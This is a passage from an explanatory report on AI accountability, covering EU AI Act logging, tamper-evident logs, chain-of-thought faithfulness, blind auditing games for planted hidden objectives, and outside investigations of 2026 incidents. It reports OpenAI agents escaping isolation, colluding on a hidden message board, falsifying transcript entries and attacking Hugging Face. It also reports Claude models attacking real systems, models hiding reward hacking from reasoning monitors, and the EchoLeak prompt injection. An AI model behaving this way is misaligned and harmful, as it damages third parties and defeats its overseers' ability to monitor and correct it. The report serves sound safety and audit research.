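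Nobody can rerun the caseworker's review. An article from the IAPP, an association for privacy and AI governance professionals, warns that companies tend to offer an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. Better evidence would be a named reviewer with the authority to decide, the conditions that require that person to step in, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* similarly argues that logs covering only inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors would miss the source of many serious failures, which arise when people are unclear about who is responsible for what or do not exercise the oversight assigned to them. In Ana's case, the nine seconds suggest a cursory review, but the caseworker may have read the file earlier.

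### What EU law will require

*Article 12* of the AI Act requires high-risk systems, the Act's category for uses such as hiring and credit assessment, to be technically capable of recording events automatically over their lifetime. The logs have to record events that help to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, to monitor the system once it is on the market, and to let the organisation that uses it monitor its operation.

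For most systems, the article requires a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose but does not list the fields to log. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where the log must contain at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The article does not mention temperatures, prompts or retrieved documents, so Ana's lender would have to work out which of these it needs. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* helps engineers somewhat by matching kinds of record to the purposes in the article. For example, a log of the system's outputs helps to identify the inputs behind unwanted behaviour, while tracing that behaviour back to training data requires records of the training experiments.

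Two other articles set how long organisations must keep logs. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, covers providers, the companies that develop a system or put their name on it. Article 26, set out on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, covers deployers, the organisations that use a system. Both must keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. Deployers that are financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law requires.

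Ana complained after eight months. A lender that deleted its logs after six months would have met the minimum, but might struggle to argue that this was appropriate for a loan that runs for years. Model developers' default retention periods can be much shorter. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic normally stored inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years after a violation of its usage policies, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing.

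None of these duties applies yet. According to the National Law Review, an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone systems, including those for credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The pneumonia classifier would presumably belong to this second group.

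Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging by AI systems, was still a draft in 2025. A company that follows it can presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers only if the standard becomes a European harmonised standard and the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Publication alone would not make the standard binding in Europe.

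### When another company holds the evidence

Jankov and Piernot (2026), in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, point out that the organisation that must explain a decision often does not hold the evidence needed to explain it. Companies that connect to an outside AI service often log inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the retrieved documents, the thresholds or any later processing of the result. Suppliers also update or replace hosted models, so a system tested in spring may behave differently in autumn.

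Ana's lender might hold only her application and the word "refuse". The company that sold it the screening software has the standing instructions, the developer of the language model knows which version was running, and the credit register has a record of what it reported. The retention duties cover only logs under each company's control, so the lender could comply fully with Article 26 and still be unable to answer Ana. Its suppliers may also be reluctant to hand over records that show the fault was theirs.

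The security flaw EchoLeak shows that public information about a failure can leave its cause unclear. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private information without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public information that Copilot's safeguards had failed to filter the instructions, but not whether the model had mistaken the instructions for the user's own or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. These faults might need different repairs, and telling them apart would require the model's inputs and written reasoning.

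A lender can reduce the problem by writing access to logs into its contracts before it starts using a system. It can also make its own record of everything that passes between its computers and the supplier's, but it would still depend on the supplier to report which version of the hosted model was running.

### The ethical black box

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot or autonomous system carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously store its sensor data and relevant internal states. They argued that investigators would need such a record to discover how and why a robot caused an accident, and that the public was unlikely to trust robots that lacked a recorder.

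If a care robot knocks someone over, its recorder could show whether its camera had detected the person, what movement its software had commanded, and whether the motors had carried it out. Investigators could then tell whether the robot had failed to detect the person or had detected them and responded wrongly. The records would also be stored in one place and timestamped by one clock, unlike those of Ana's loan.

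With a robot run by a neural network, it is less clear which internal states are relevant, and storing all the activations many times a second could take an enormous amount of space. A recorder can instead store the sensor data, the exact version of the parameters and anything the network carries over from one moment to the next. An investigator can later use these to recompute the activations, apart from small rounding differences, and apply the same interpretability methods as for any other run of the network.

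### Tamper-evident logs

Whoever keeps a log can usually edit it, and after an accident or a complaint they may want to. The hash functions that identify datasets and model files can make such edits visible. Each new entry, $e_i$, is hashed together with the hash of the entry before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

If the lender changes the recorded time of the caseworker's confirmation from nine seconds after the refusal to nine minutes, the hash of that entry changes, and so does every hash after it. Anyone who recomputes the chain will find that the entries no longer match the stored hashes.

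The chain alone does not stop the lender from altering the entry and recomputing all the later hashes, so someone else needs to hold copies of some hashes. For example, the lender could send its latest hash to an independent auditor every hour. Each hash reveals nothing useful about customers, but it commits the lender to every entry up to that point. If the lender rewrites the 10:42 entry after sending the 11:00 hash, the new chain won't reproduce the hash the auditor holds.

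This leaves the lender up to an hour to edit an entry, and more frequent deposits would shorten that time. As with a signed training record, the lender could also enter a false time in the first place or leave out an event. Hashes cannot restore lost text. If the lender deletes Ana's application, the chain can confirm that a copy from elsewhere is genuine, but without a copy there is nothing to replay.

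Data protection law may require the lender to delete personal data, which seems to conflict with keeping a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. The lender can avoid much of the conflict by storing each customer's details outside the chain and putting only a hash of them in it, computed with a random number so that nobody can guess the details from the hash. The lender can then delete the details and the random number later without altering the chain.

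### Written reasoning as evidence

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Ana's log might contain the sentence "Her debts are too high for her income." This might be the reason for the refusal. Each word the model writes becomes part of its input for the next word, so the reasoning can influence the answer. But the input also includes the whole application, and the answer can depend on something in it that the reasoning leaves out, such as the missed payment.

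Researchers call reasoning faithful if it matches what actually led to the answer. To test this, they need to know one of the causes independently, so they usually introduce one themselves. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint at a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), when a model used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek's R1. Both models are now old, so these figures are weak evidence of how often current ones would mention a hint, but they do show that fluent, relevant reasoning can omit a cause.

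Written reasoning is more useful to an auditor when it contains an admission. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) showed that a second language model could read a model's chain of thought and catch it exploiting loopholes, such as subverting the tests in coding tasks. A plan to cheat in a transcript is good evidence of cheating, especially if the actions that follow fit the plan. Finding no such plan is much weaker evidence that the model behaved properly, because it may have cheated without mentioning it.

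The faithfulness of a model's reasoning may depend on training details that seem unrelated to honesty. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, told models about weaknesses in a coding test and asked them not to exploit these. During reinforcement learning, the models learned to exploit them anyway. One model was trained with a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from its original outputs. It cheated while its reasoning suggested otherwise, whereas the reasoning of the model trained without the penalty matched its behaviour. Possibly the penalty did more to preserve the original model's innocent-sounding reasoning than to restrain the cheating, which training rewarded. With only two runs, the difference may also be partly due to chance.

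A model could also shape its reasoning to satisfy whoever reads it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* finds that models are poor at this, and regards that as reassuring for safety. But Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its chain of thought than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test did not yet exist. Some reasoning may also never appear as text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays press reports that OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it work outside the usual written sequence.

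Ana's lender does best to treat the sentence about her debts as a hypothesis. An auditor can test it by halving the debts in the logged input and rerunning the model. If the probability of "refuse" stays at 60%, the debts probably did not decide the outcome.

### Google's penalised reasoning

Training can unintentionally make written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, or getting a good score without doing the task properly, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. A scorer that can read the reasoning catches a shortcut more easily when the model mentions it there. Unmentioned shortcuts therefore score better, and training makes them more common.

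Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes, describes a small training run that did not contribute to any released model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

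Together, these figures imply that silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silently, and the total grew by 26%, it took 126 at the end, about 46 of them silently. The number of shortcuts the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. The telltale words declined much more than that, so the model may also have become vaguer about the shortcuts it still mentioned.

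Google compared this run with a similar one in which the scorer could not see the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which makes the penalty by far the most likely cause of the decline. OpenAI's goblin inquiry lacked this kind of comparison. Google's comparison does not show how much of the effect would appear in a larger run, or with a scorer that saw the reasoning only occasionally.

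### Redwood's review of OpenAI's accident

OpenAI had to answer that question for models it had already released, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines how it did so. During reinforcement learning for several models, the language models that graded the attempts could read the chain of thought. OpenAI discovered this by running a tool it had built to detect such grading on past training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the attempts.

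OpenAI concluded that the accident was unlikely to have done much damage, mainly because access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the grades and the models' monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected training. This score measures how much a reader can learn about a model's behaviour from its reasoning. OpenAI also repeated the training of a smaller model, GPT-5.4 Instant, without the fault and found the same score, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

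Redwood mostly agreed, and estimated that this evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. Its remaining doubts are about effects too small or too rare for OpenAI's measurements to detect. A grader that could see the reasoning and one that couldn't agreed about as often as two graders that couldn't see it and had slightly different instructions. If the two graders that couldn't see it disagree on, say, 3% of attempts, the comparison could easily miss an effect on 1%.

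Redwood gives an example of what might have gone undetected. Suppose that in 0.1% of the affected attempts, the model wrote that it wanted to gain power, and that the grader marked down only those attempts. They would make up 0.1% of 1.5% of all attempts, or 15 in every million (the review prints a figure ten times larger, apparently by mistake). The model might learn to stop writing such things, and the monitorability score would not change, because the rest of its reasoning would be as informative as before. A reader could probably still detect a harmful action from the reasoning, but would lose a warning about the model's aims before it acted on them. Redwood estimated a chance of about 3% that the accident had suppressed such statements.

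Whether 15 attempts in a million are enough to teach a model anything depends on the total number of attempts. OpenAI knows the total but treats the scale of its training as a commercial secret, and Redwood considered the total the most important fact missing from the published account. OpenAI ran experiments on how much grading it takes to change a model's reasoning, and all but one involved more affected attempts than any of the released models had. But these experiments tested other properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, and rare statements about a model's aims might respond differently. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought the power-seeking example was unlikely, but could not share their reasons.

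OpenAI showed Redwood a draft and then added answers to all of Redwood's most important questions, which is more than an outside reviewer can usually expect. Redwood still wrote that the published evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of selecting it. Such a reader would want to know how much seeing the reasoning changed the grades on average, relative to how much grades varied in training, and would want experiments aimed at rare statements.

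Avoiding this accident would not guarantee faithful reasoning either. Redwood points out that OpenAI sometimes trains models on the outputs of earlier ones, so a habit of leaving things out could pass from one model to the next, as the goblins may have done. Rewarding only the final answers can also change the reasoning that precedes them. The accident also happened at Anthropic, where graders had access to the reasoning in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for three models, including Opus 4.6. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood adds that Anthropic did not rely much on readable reasoning when arguing that those models were safe. An auditor who does rely on it needs to ask what the graders could see during training, because the transcripts won't show it.

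## What outside investigators can find: blind tests and a real incident

Redwood had no known answer to check its estimates about OpenAI's grading accident against, and nearly all real audits have the same problem. To measure how well investigators do, researchers give a model a known fault, tell the investigators nothing about it, and see whether they find it.

### Anthropic's auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a blind test in which one group of researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a hidden objective and four other teams tried to work out what the objective was.

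The objective was to please the reward models that score a chatbot's answers during training. The first group planted it as follows:

1. They invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving a high score to any recipe that contains chocolate. They then trained the model on generated documents that presented these errors as real.
2. They trained it to exploit 47 of the errors, for example by adding chocolate to dishes where it doesn't belong.
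3. They also trained it never to admit why it did this.

The model also exploited the other five errors, although nobody had trained it to. Those five had nothing in common with the 47 except that the documents described them all as ways to get a high score. The researchers could therefore be confident that the model had learned a general objective and not just 47 separate habits.

Three of the four teams received a sample of the training data along with the model, and the teams' access to the model also varied. After exploring freely, each team learned of one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. A correct answer had to attribute the behaviour to systematic errors in reward models and identify the 52 errors.

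Investigators found many clues by talking to the model. It put chocolate in a sushi recipe and wrote that this added depth of flavour. When asked to rate its personality, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When investigators wrote the start of a private note and had the model continue it, the model sometimes wrote that it should avoid mentioning reward models.

Three teams gave the correct answer. Their breakthrough was finding the small part of the training data that described the errors, after which they could read the list of errors in the documents or ask the model for it. The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into features, to look for features that became active when the prompt mentioned an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors". One of these features was also active on the documents about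 reward models.

Anthropic's researchers found the documents just as easily by searching the training data for text similar in meaning to the same prompt, which weakened the initial impression that this was a way to extract something the model knew but would not reveal. The autoencoder was more useful when the investigator started from a strange recipe and had no suspicion about its cause. Searching the data for text like a chocolate omelette recipe finds only more recipes. But features for reward-model errors were active while the model was writing that recipe, and switching them on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate.

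Only the team without training data failed. This fits the other teams' experience, but the four teams also differed in ability and in their access to the model, so the result cannot show how much the data alone contributed. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance. It also points out that real faults may not come from a small set of documents that fully explains them.

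### An AI investigator and 56 models

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the investigator, so they could repeat the test thousands of times. They chose 14 behaviours, including constant flattery, invented citations on AI safety, and a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in a Llama model by training it on either conversations that demonstrated the behaviour or documents that described it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess. They made one model for each combination, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

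The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have long overtaken. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had an additional tool. At the end of a run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran each configuration 16 times on each model. These are some of the results:

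| Additional tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, or having it continue raw text | about 35% |
| Writing the start of the answer, with a helper model that generates varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Continuing raw text, with the same kind of helper | 58.0% |
| Reports of conversations that another auditing program had held with the model | 30.9% |
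| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools did not require access to the model's internals. Tools that used internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models, those that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the same tools made the agent slightly less successful. The hardest models had learned from demonstrations and then received the stronger training. Average success on them was 22.2%, and no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

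Several tools produced good evidence, but the agent failed to use it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it. One is that the agent can neglect a tool altogether. It never had the model continue raw text in two thirds of the runs where that tool was available. The helper model overcame this by generating many prompts itself.

Tools could also distract the agent. When it read the other program's reports, it questioned the model only about a third as often as usual. In half of those runs, it used its questions to follow up on ideas from the reports, such as self-preservation, which it rarely raised otherwise. Steering models towards honesty often made them confess to faults they did not have, and the agent then investigated these false confessions.

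In other cases the agent had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder displayed features about the input and output format of programming contests, but the agent responded by asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Another model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The reports described this directly, but the agent classified it as sycophancy.

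The scoring was also generous. An auditor who made ten accusations against a company and was right about only one would not be much help to it. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the results do not show how often the agent would accuse a sound model. However, a stronger investigator might well use the tools better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap may narrow as agents improve.

### Are planted faults easier to find?

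One objection to both tests is that researchers planted the behaviour by briefly training a finished model on a narrow set of examples, whereas faults in real models arise differently. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a finding by Minder and colleagues that such training changes a small part of the model's internal representations in a way people can interpret. A fault that developed gradually during months of reinforcement learning might not leave such a compact trace. The investigators also knew there was something to find, as in the crosscoder tests.

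Other differences make the planted faults harder to find. The researchers had trained these models to hide their behaviour, while an accidental fault may be plainly visible in a model's written reasoning. An auditor of a widely used model may also have user complaints to start from, as OpenAI did with the goblins.

It is therefore hard to say whether the 58% success rate overstates or understates how often real audits would succeed. The tests are more useful for comparing methods, though even a comparison may hold for only some kinds of training. Goodfire's work on OLMo 2 avoided the objection by tracing a behaviour that nobody had planted, but the researchers already knew which behaviour they wanted to explain. A method can be good at explaining a known fault and poor at finding an unknown one, or the reverse.

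### What each level of access allows

Suppose an auditor wants to know why Anthropic's model put chocolate in an omelette. With queries alone, they can describe the behaviour by finding out which recipes get chocolate and whether a request for authentic cooking prevents it. They can guess at the cause and ask the model, but this model was trained to conceal the cause. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another auditing game in which queries alone were not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

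The most successful tools in AuditBench require a query interface that lets the investigator write the start of the model's answer, or have the model continue text outside the normal chat format. An ordinary customer account may offer neither, so an auditor should ask for both before starting.

With access to the model's internals, the auditor can find the features that are active while the model writes the recipe, switch them off, and see whether the chocolate disappears. This can establish part of the mechanism and suggest what to look for in the training data, but only someone who has the data can check. With training records, the auditor can find the documents about reward models, identify the checkpoint at which the behaviour appeared, and, if the company will pay for it, retrain the model without those documents.

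Staff can supply information that nobody wrote down, such as why a dataset includes certain material, which runs failed, and what an unexplained abbreviation in a log means. Their memories can be wrong and their employer has an interest in the result, so the auditor should check what they say against the records where possible.

Investigators may get these kinds of access in a different order. They might have access to a company's staff and thousands of transcripts but be unable to query the model. The outsiders who investigated the most serious incident of 2026 at OpenAI were in roughly this position.

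### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other and from the internet found ways around both restrictions. They communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed its models' involvement on 21 July. Eight days later it agreed on an outside investigation with Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

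Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI, rather than the planned two, for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the attack. That search favoured attackers, so the transcripts were a poor basis for estimating how many agents communicated without attacking anyone. The investigators pointed this out, and OpenAI twice invited them back. On the last visit, OpenAI supplied a larger, overlapping set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board.

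They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, all including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. The extra visits substantially changed their report. For example, they had thought a recurring word in the messages referred to a phase of a project, and learned only on the third visit that it was the name an agent had given itself.

To check how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that their transcripts covered a little over 90% of that activity. Most of the transcripts had small gaps, and some broke off early. A random check takes little work, and an auditor could ask for one whenever a company has chosen the records.

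The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run, but not for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these with the time and computing power available. Without them, it was difficult to tell which agents had influenced others, because an agent can only have copied an idea from a message that already existed. The investigators estimated the missing times and tested their method on 20 actions for which OpenAI retrieved the exact times.

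Agents had also falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small experiments. The investigators could not rule out other falsified entries they had missed.

### An AI analyst with a possible bias

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even if each had only one million, or about 750,000 words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one and more than thirty years of full-time work to read them all. The investigators had six days, so they delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The agents used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only partly check.

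The analysis contained errors. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent under investigation had described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as if it were harmless, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The published report may therefore be too charitable about the investigated agents' motives in places where nobody read the original transcript closely.

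GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation, and about 5% of the agents in the attack were running it. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they say they might not have noticed if it had. They warn that relying on it for analysis could weaken the investigation (Perrigo, 2026, *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*).

A model from another developer would at least not have been analysing its own conduct, though OpenAI might have objected to sending its transcripts elsewhere. Borrowing a method from the blind tests, investigators could also insert a few invented events into copies of the transcripts and measure how many the analyst finds and how fairly it describes them. This would not catch every kind of error, but it would give readers an error rate instead of only a warning.

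### What the investigators could and could not answer

The agreement covered seven questions. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, their attempts at concealment and their collaboration. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test had contributed to the behaviour.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents already knew how to produce the answers to their tasks when they attacked Hugging Face. The agents had read a paper about the test and wrongly inferred that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had not obtained in the intended way. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the grader worked. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, then joined in because it might help the other agents.

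Written reasoning can be unfaithful, but here the agents' actions support what they wrote. If they had wanted only the answers, they would have had little reason to continue after finding them. A stronger test would be to rerun the agents with an instruction that no grader would read their transcripts, and see whether they lost interest in how the grading worked. The investigators could not do this with the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either.

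OpenAI's own technical report describes the motive differently. According to OpenAI, the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks and hoped to find them at Hugging Face. The motive matters for prevention because keeping the answers somewhere safe helps against agents that attack to steal them, but would do much less to stop agents that already have the answers and are worried about the grader. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the agreement.

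On the seventh question, the two reports largely agree. Many of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks searched widely for some way to cheat. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, but that these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

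$$\frac{0.93 / 0.22}{0.07 / 0.78} \approx 47$$

This is strong evidence that impossible tasks helped trigger the behaviour. It does not explain why these models responded to an impossible task by attacking another company instead of reporting that they were stuck. In Mayr's example, a warbler that was already ready to leave did so on a cold night. The impossible task is like the cold night, and what made the models ready to attack is still unexplained.

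The agreement did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its response. OpenAI could redact any information that was not already public, and one of the passages it removed was about how the main model had been trained and used. OpenAI also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so the investigators had to paraphrase the rest. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where their report notes it.

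### OpenAI's account of the training

OpenAI did examine the training. It searched language models' written reasoning and outputs from millions of past attempts for earlier signs of the same behaviour, and it describes three developments.

Cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one task, a model had to recreate software without seeing the original, but it found a way to copy the original and received a positive reward. The model that drove the attack had also increasingly learned to probe its surroundings for tools it was not supposed to use, especially when the proper ones were missing or broken. Agents sometimes improvised ways to communicate during training. The overall rate stayed fairly constant in the run that OpenAI examined, but serious cases, such as sharing data they should not have shared, rose sharply.

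OpenAI thinks the improvised communication began as a side effect of teaching models to work together through an official tool. It had also deliberately trained the main model to be persistent, and agents that worked longer were more likely to join the message board. This may be partly because they had more time to come across it.

This account is plausible, and much more specific than blaming "the training data". But the evidence is weaker than in the goblin inquiry, where OpenAI compared the scores of different attempts at the same task. Here OpenAI gives examples of rewarded cheating without showing that cheating attempts scored better than comparable honest ones. A rising rate might also mean that the model was becoming more capable and so succeeded more often at something it had attempted from the start.

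OpenAI could test its explanation by training twice from a checkpoint saved before the rise, once with the original tasks and once with the faulty tasks repaired and the cheats blocked, but it describes no such experiment. It did find that the tendency to break into systems during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when models ran with the instructions and software from OpenAI's products. As with the retirement of the Nerdy personality, the drop is not evidence of how the models acquired the behaviour.

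OpenAI's own decisions also contributed to the incident. OpenAI reports that staff noticed unusual activity on 27 June, traced it to the same kind of test, and advised that there was no need to stop. Its leaders did not recognise the significance of the agents' communication in early July, and the tests resumed on 7 July. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) found OpenAI's report disappointing because it contained so little reflection on decision-making and safety culture. The outside investigators could not fill that gap because the agreement did not let them assess OpenAI's response.

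### METR's proposal

METR had published a broader plan for such investigations on 28 July, the day before the agreement. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to keep systematic records of incidents and to have independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst ones.

The first group of questions in the plan is about the behaviour: which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards, how their reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. The second group is about the causes: whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the company's planned remedy would address the cause. METR expects a full investigation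 to take weeks or months.

The plan also lists the access that investigators would need. At OpenAI they had only part of it:

| Access in METR's plan | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Running all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
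| Searching the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed questions |
| Retraining without suspected data | Outside the agreed questions |

The top three rows are mostly about behaviour and mechanism, and the bottom two about origin. Retraining a large model is expensive, but searching its training records for similar incidents costs much less. OpenAI did that search itself. If outsiders had been able to repeat the search on a random sample of attempts, they could have checked whether cheating had become more common and whether it had been rewarded.

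### How independent is an invited investigator?

The investigators worked at OpenAI at the company's invitation. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, selected the transcripts, provided the computing credits and commented on the draft. METR responds to doubts about its independence partly by saying that it takes no payment for such work. The credits were also small compared with the roughly $71 million in funding commitments that METR reported raising in the six months to August 2026.

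A more serious worry is that METR needs companies to keep inviting it. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they did not want to discourage other companies from calling in outsiders, and that this affected their judgement in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. A reader can reasonably believe them and still suspect that a less dependent investigator would have written a harsher report.

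METR's main safeguard is to disclose the terms of its reviews. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) note that Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it made no redactions and they changed none of their conclusions. They also warn that they worked only from Anthropic's own report. The limits of disclosure are clearer in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers know that the evidence is missing, and why, but they have to rely on METR's account of what it showed.

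Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that an evaluator should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial part of this standard. The operational part is harder to meet for any investigator who can work only where companies allow it. A legal right of access would do more to reduce that dependence than another disclosure would.

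METR once wrote that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. By a strict definition, the inquiry at OpenAI was not an audit either, because the investigators answered a list of agreed questions and did not test OpenAI's claims. A company that advertises "independent review" may mean anything from a few days' reading to a full examination, so a reader should look for the terms of access first.

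### The inquiry at Anthropic

METR's next investigation of this kind concerns Anthropic. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but someone had left the connection open by mistake. Anthropic agreed to give METR access to transcripts from outside the incident period and to let employees share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended.

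The inquiry improved the evidence before METR had reported anything. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts in July and found three incidents. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, it discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained the fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no other cases as serious.

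Anthropic also withdrew an explanation. In July it had said that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, as they had written in their reasoning. It later restarted Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, from points partway through the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. When the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Its stated belief therefore does not explain its actions very well. The investigators at OpenAI could not run this kind of experiment on the main model and had to rely much more on what the agents wrote.

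Anthropic searched its training data for the source of the model's tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, but found no single root cause. Such reasoning occurred during reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on, which is some evidence that the rewards were not encouraging it. Adding more training tasks aimed at good behaviour reduced the tendency, but, as with the swapped answers in OLMo 2's training data, a remedy can work without revealing the cause.

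METR's list of updates up to 5 November 2026 includes no findings from this inquiry, although the list also omits the report on OpenAI.

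## What an assurance argument needs from an explanation

METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's agents after the attack on Hugging Face, but an aviation regulator has to judge a system before anyone relies on it. The developer therefore has to argue that the system is safe, and engineers call this argument an assurance case. Test results are enough for some steps of the argument, while others depend on why the system behaves as it does.

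### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

The usual vocabulary comes from the ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 series of standards. Its first part, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), describes an assurance case as a set of claims supported by argument and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system, such as "this train stops within 900 metres". The evidence might be a report of 200 braking tests, and the argument is the reasoning from those tests to the claim. Developers who follow the series should also state their assumptions, for instance that the rails are dry.

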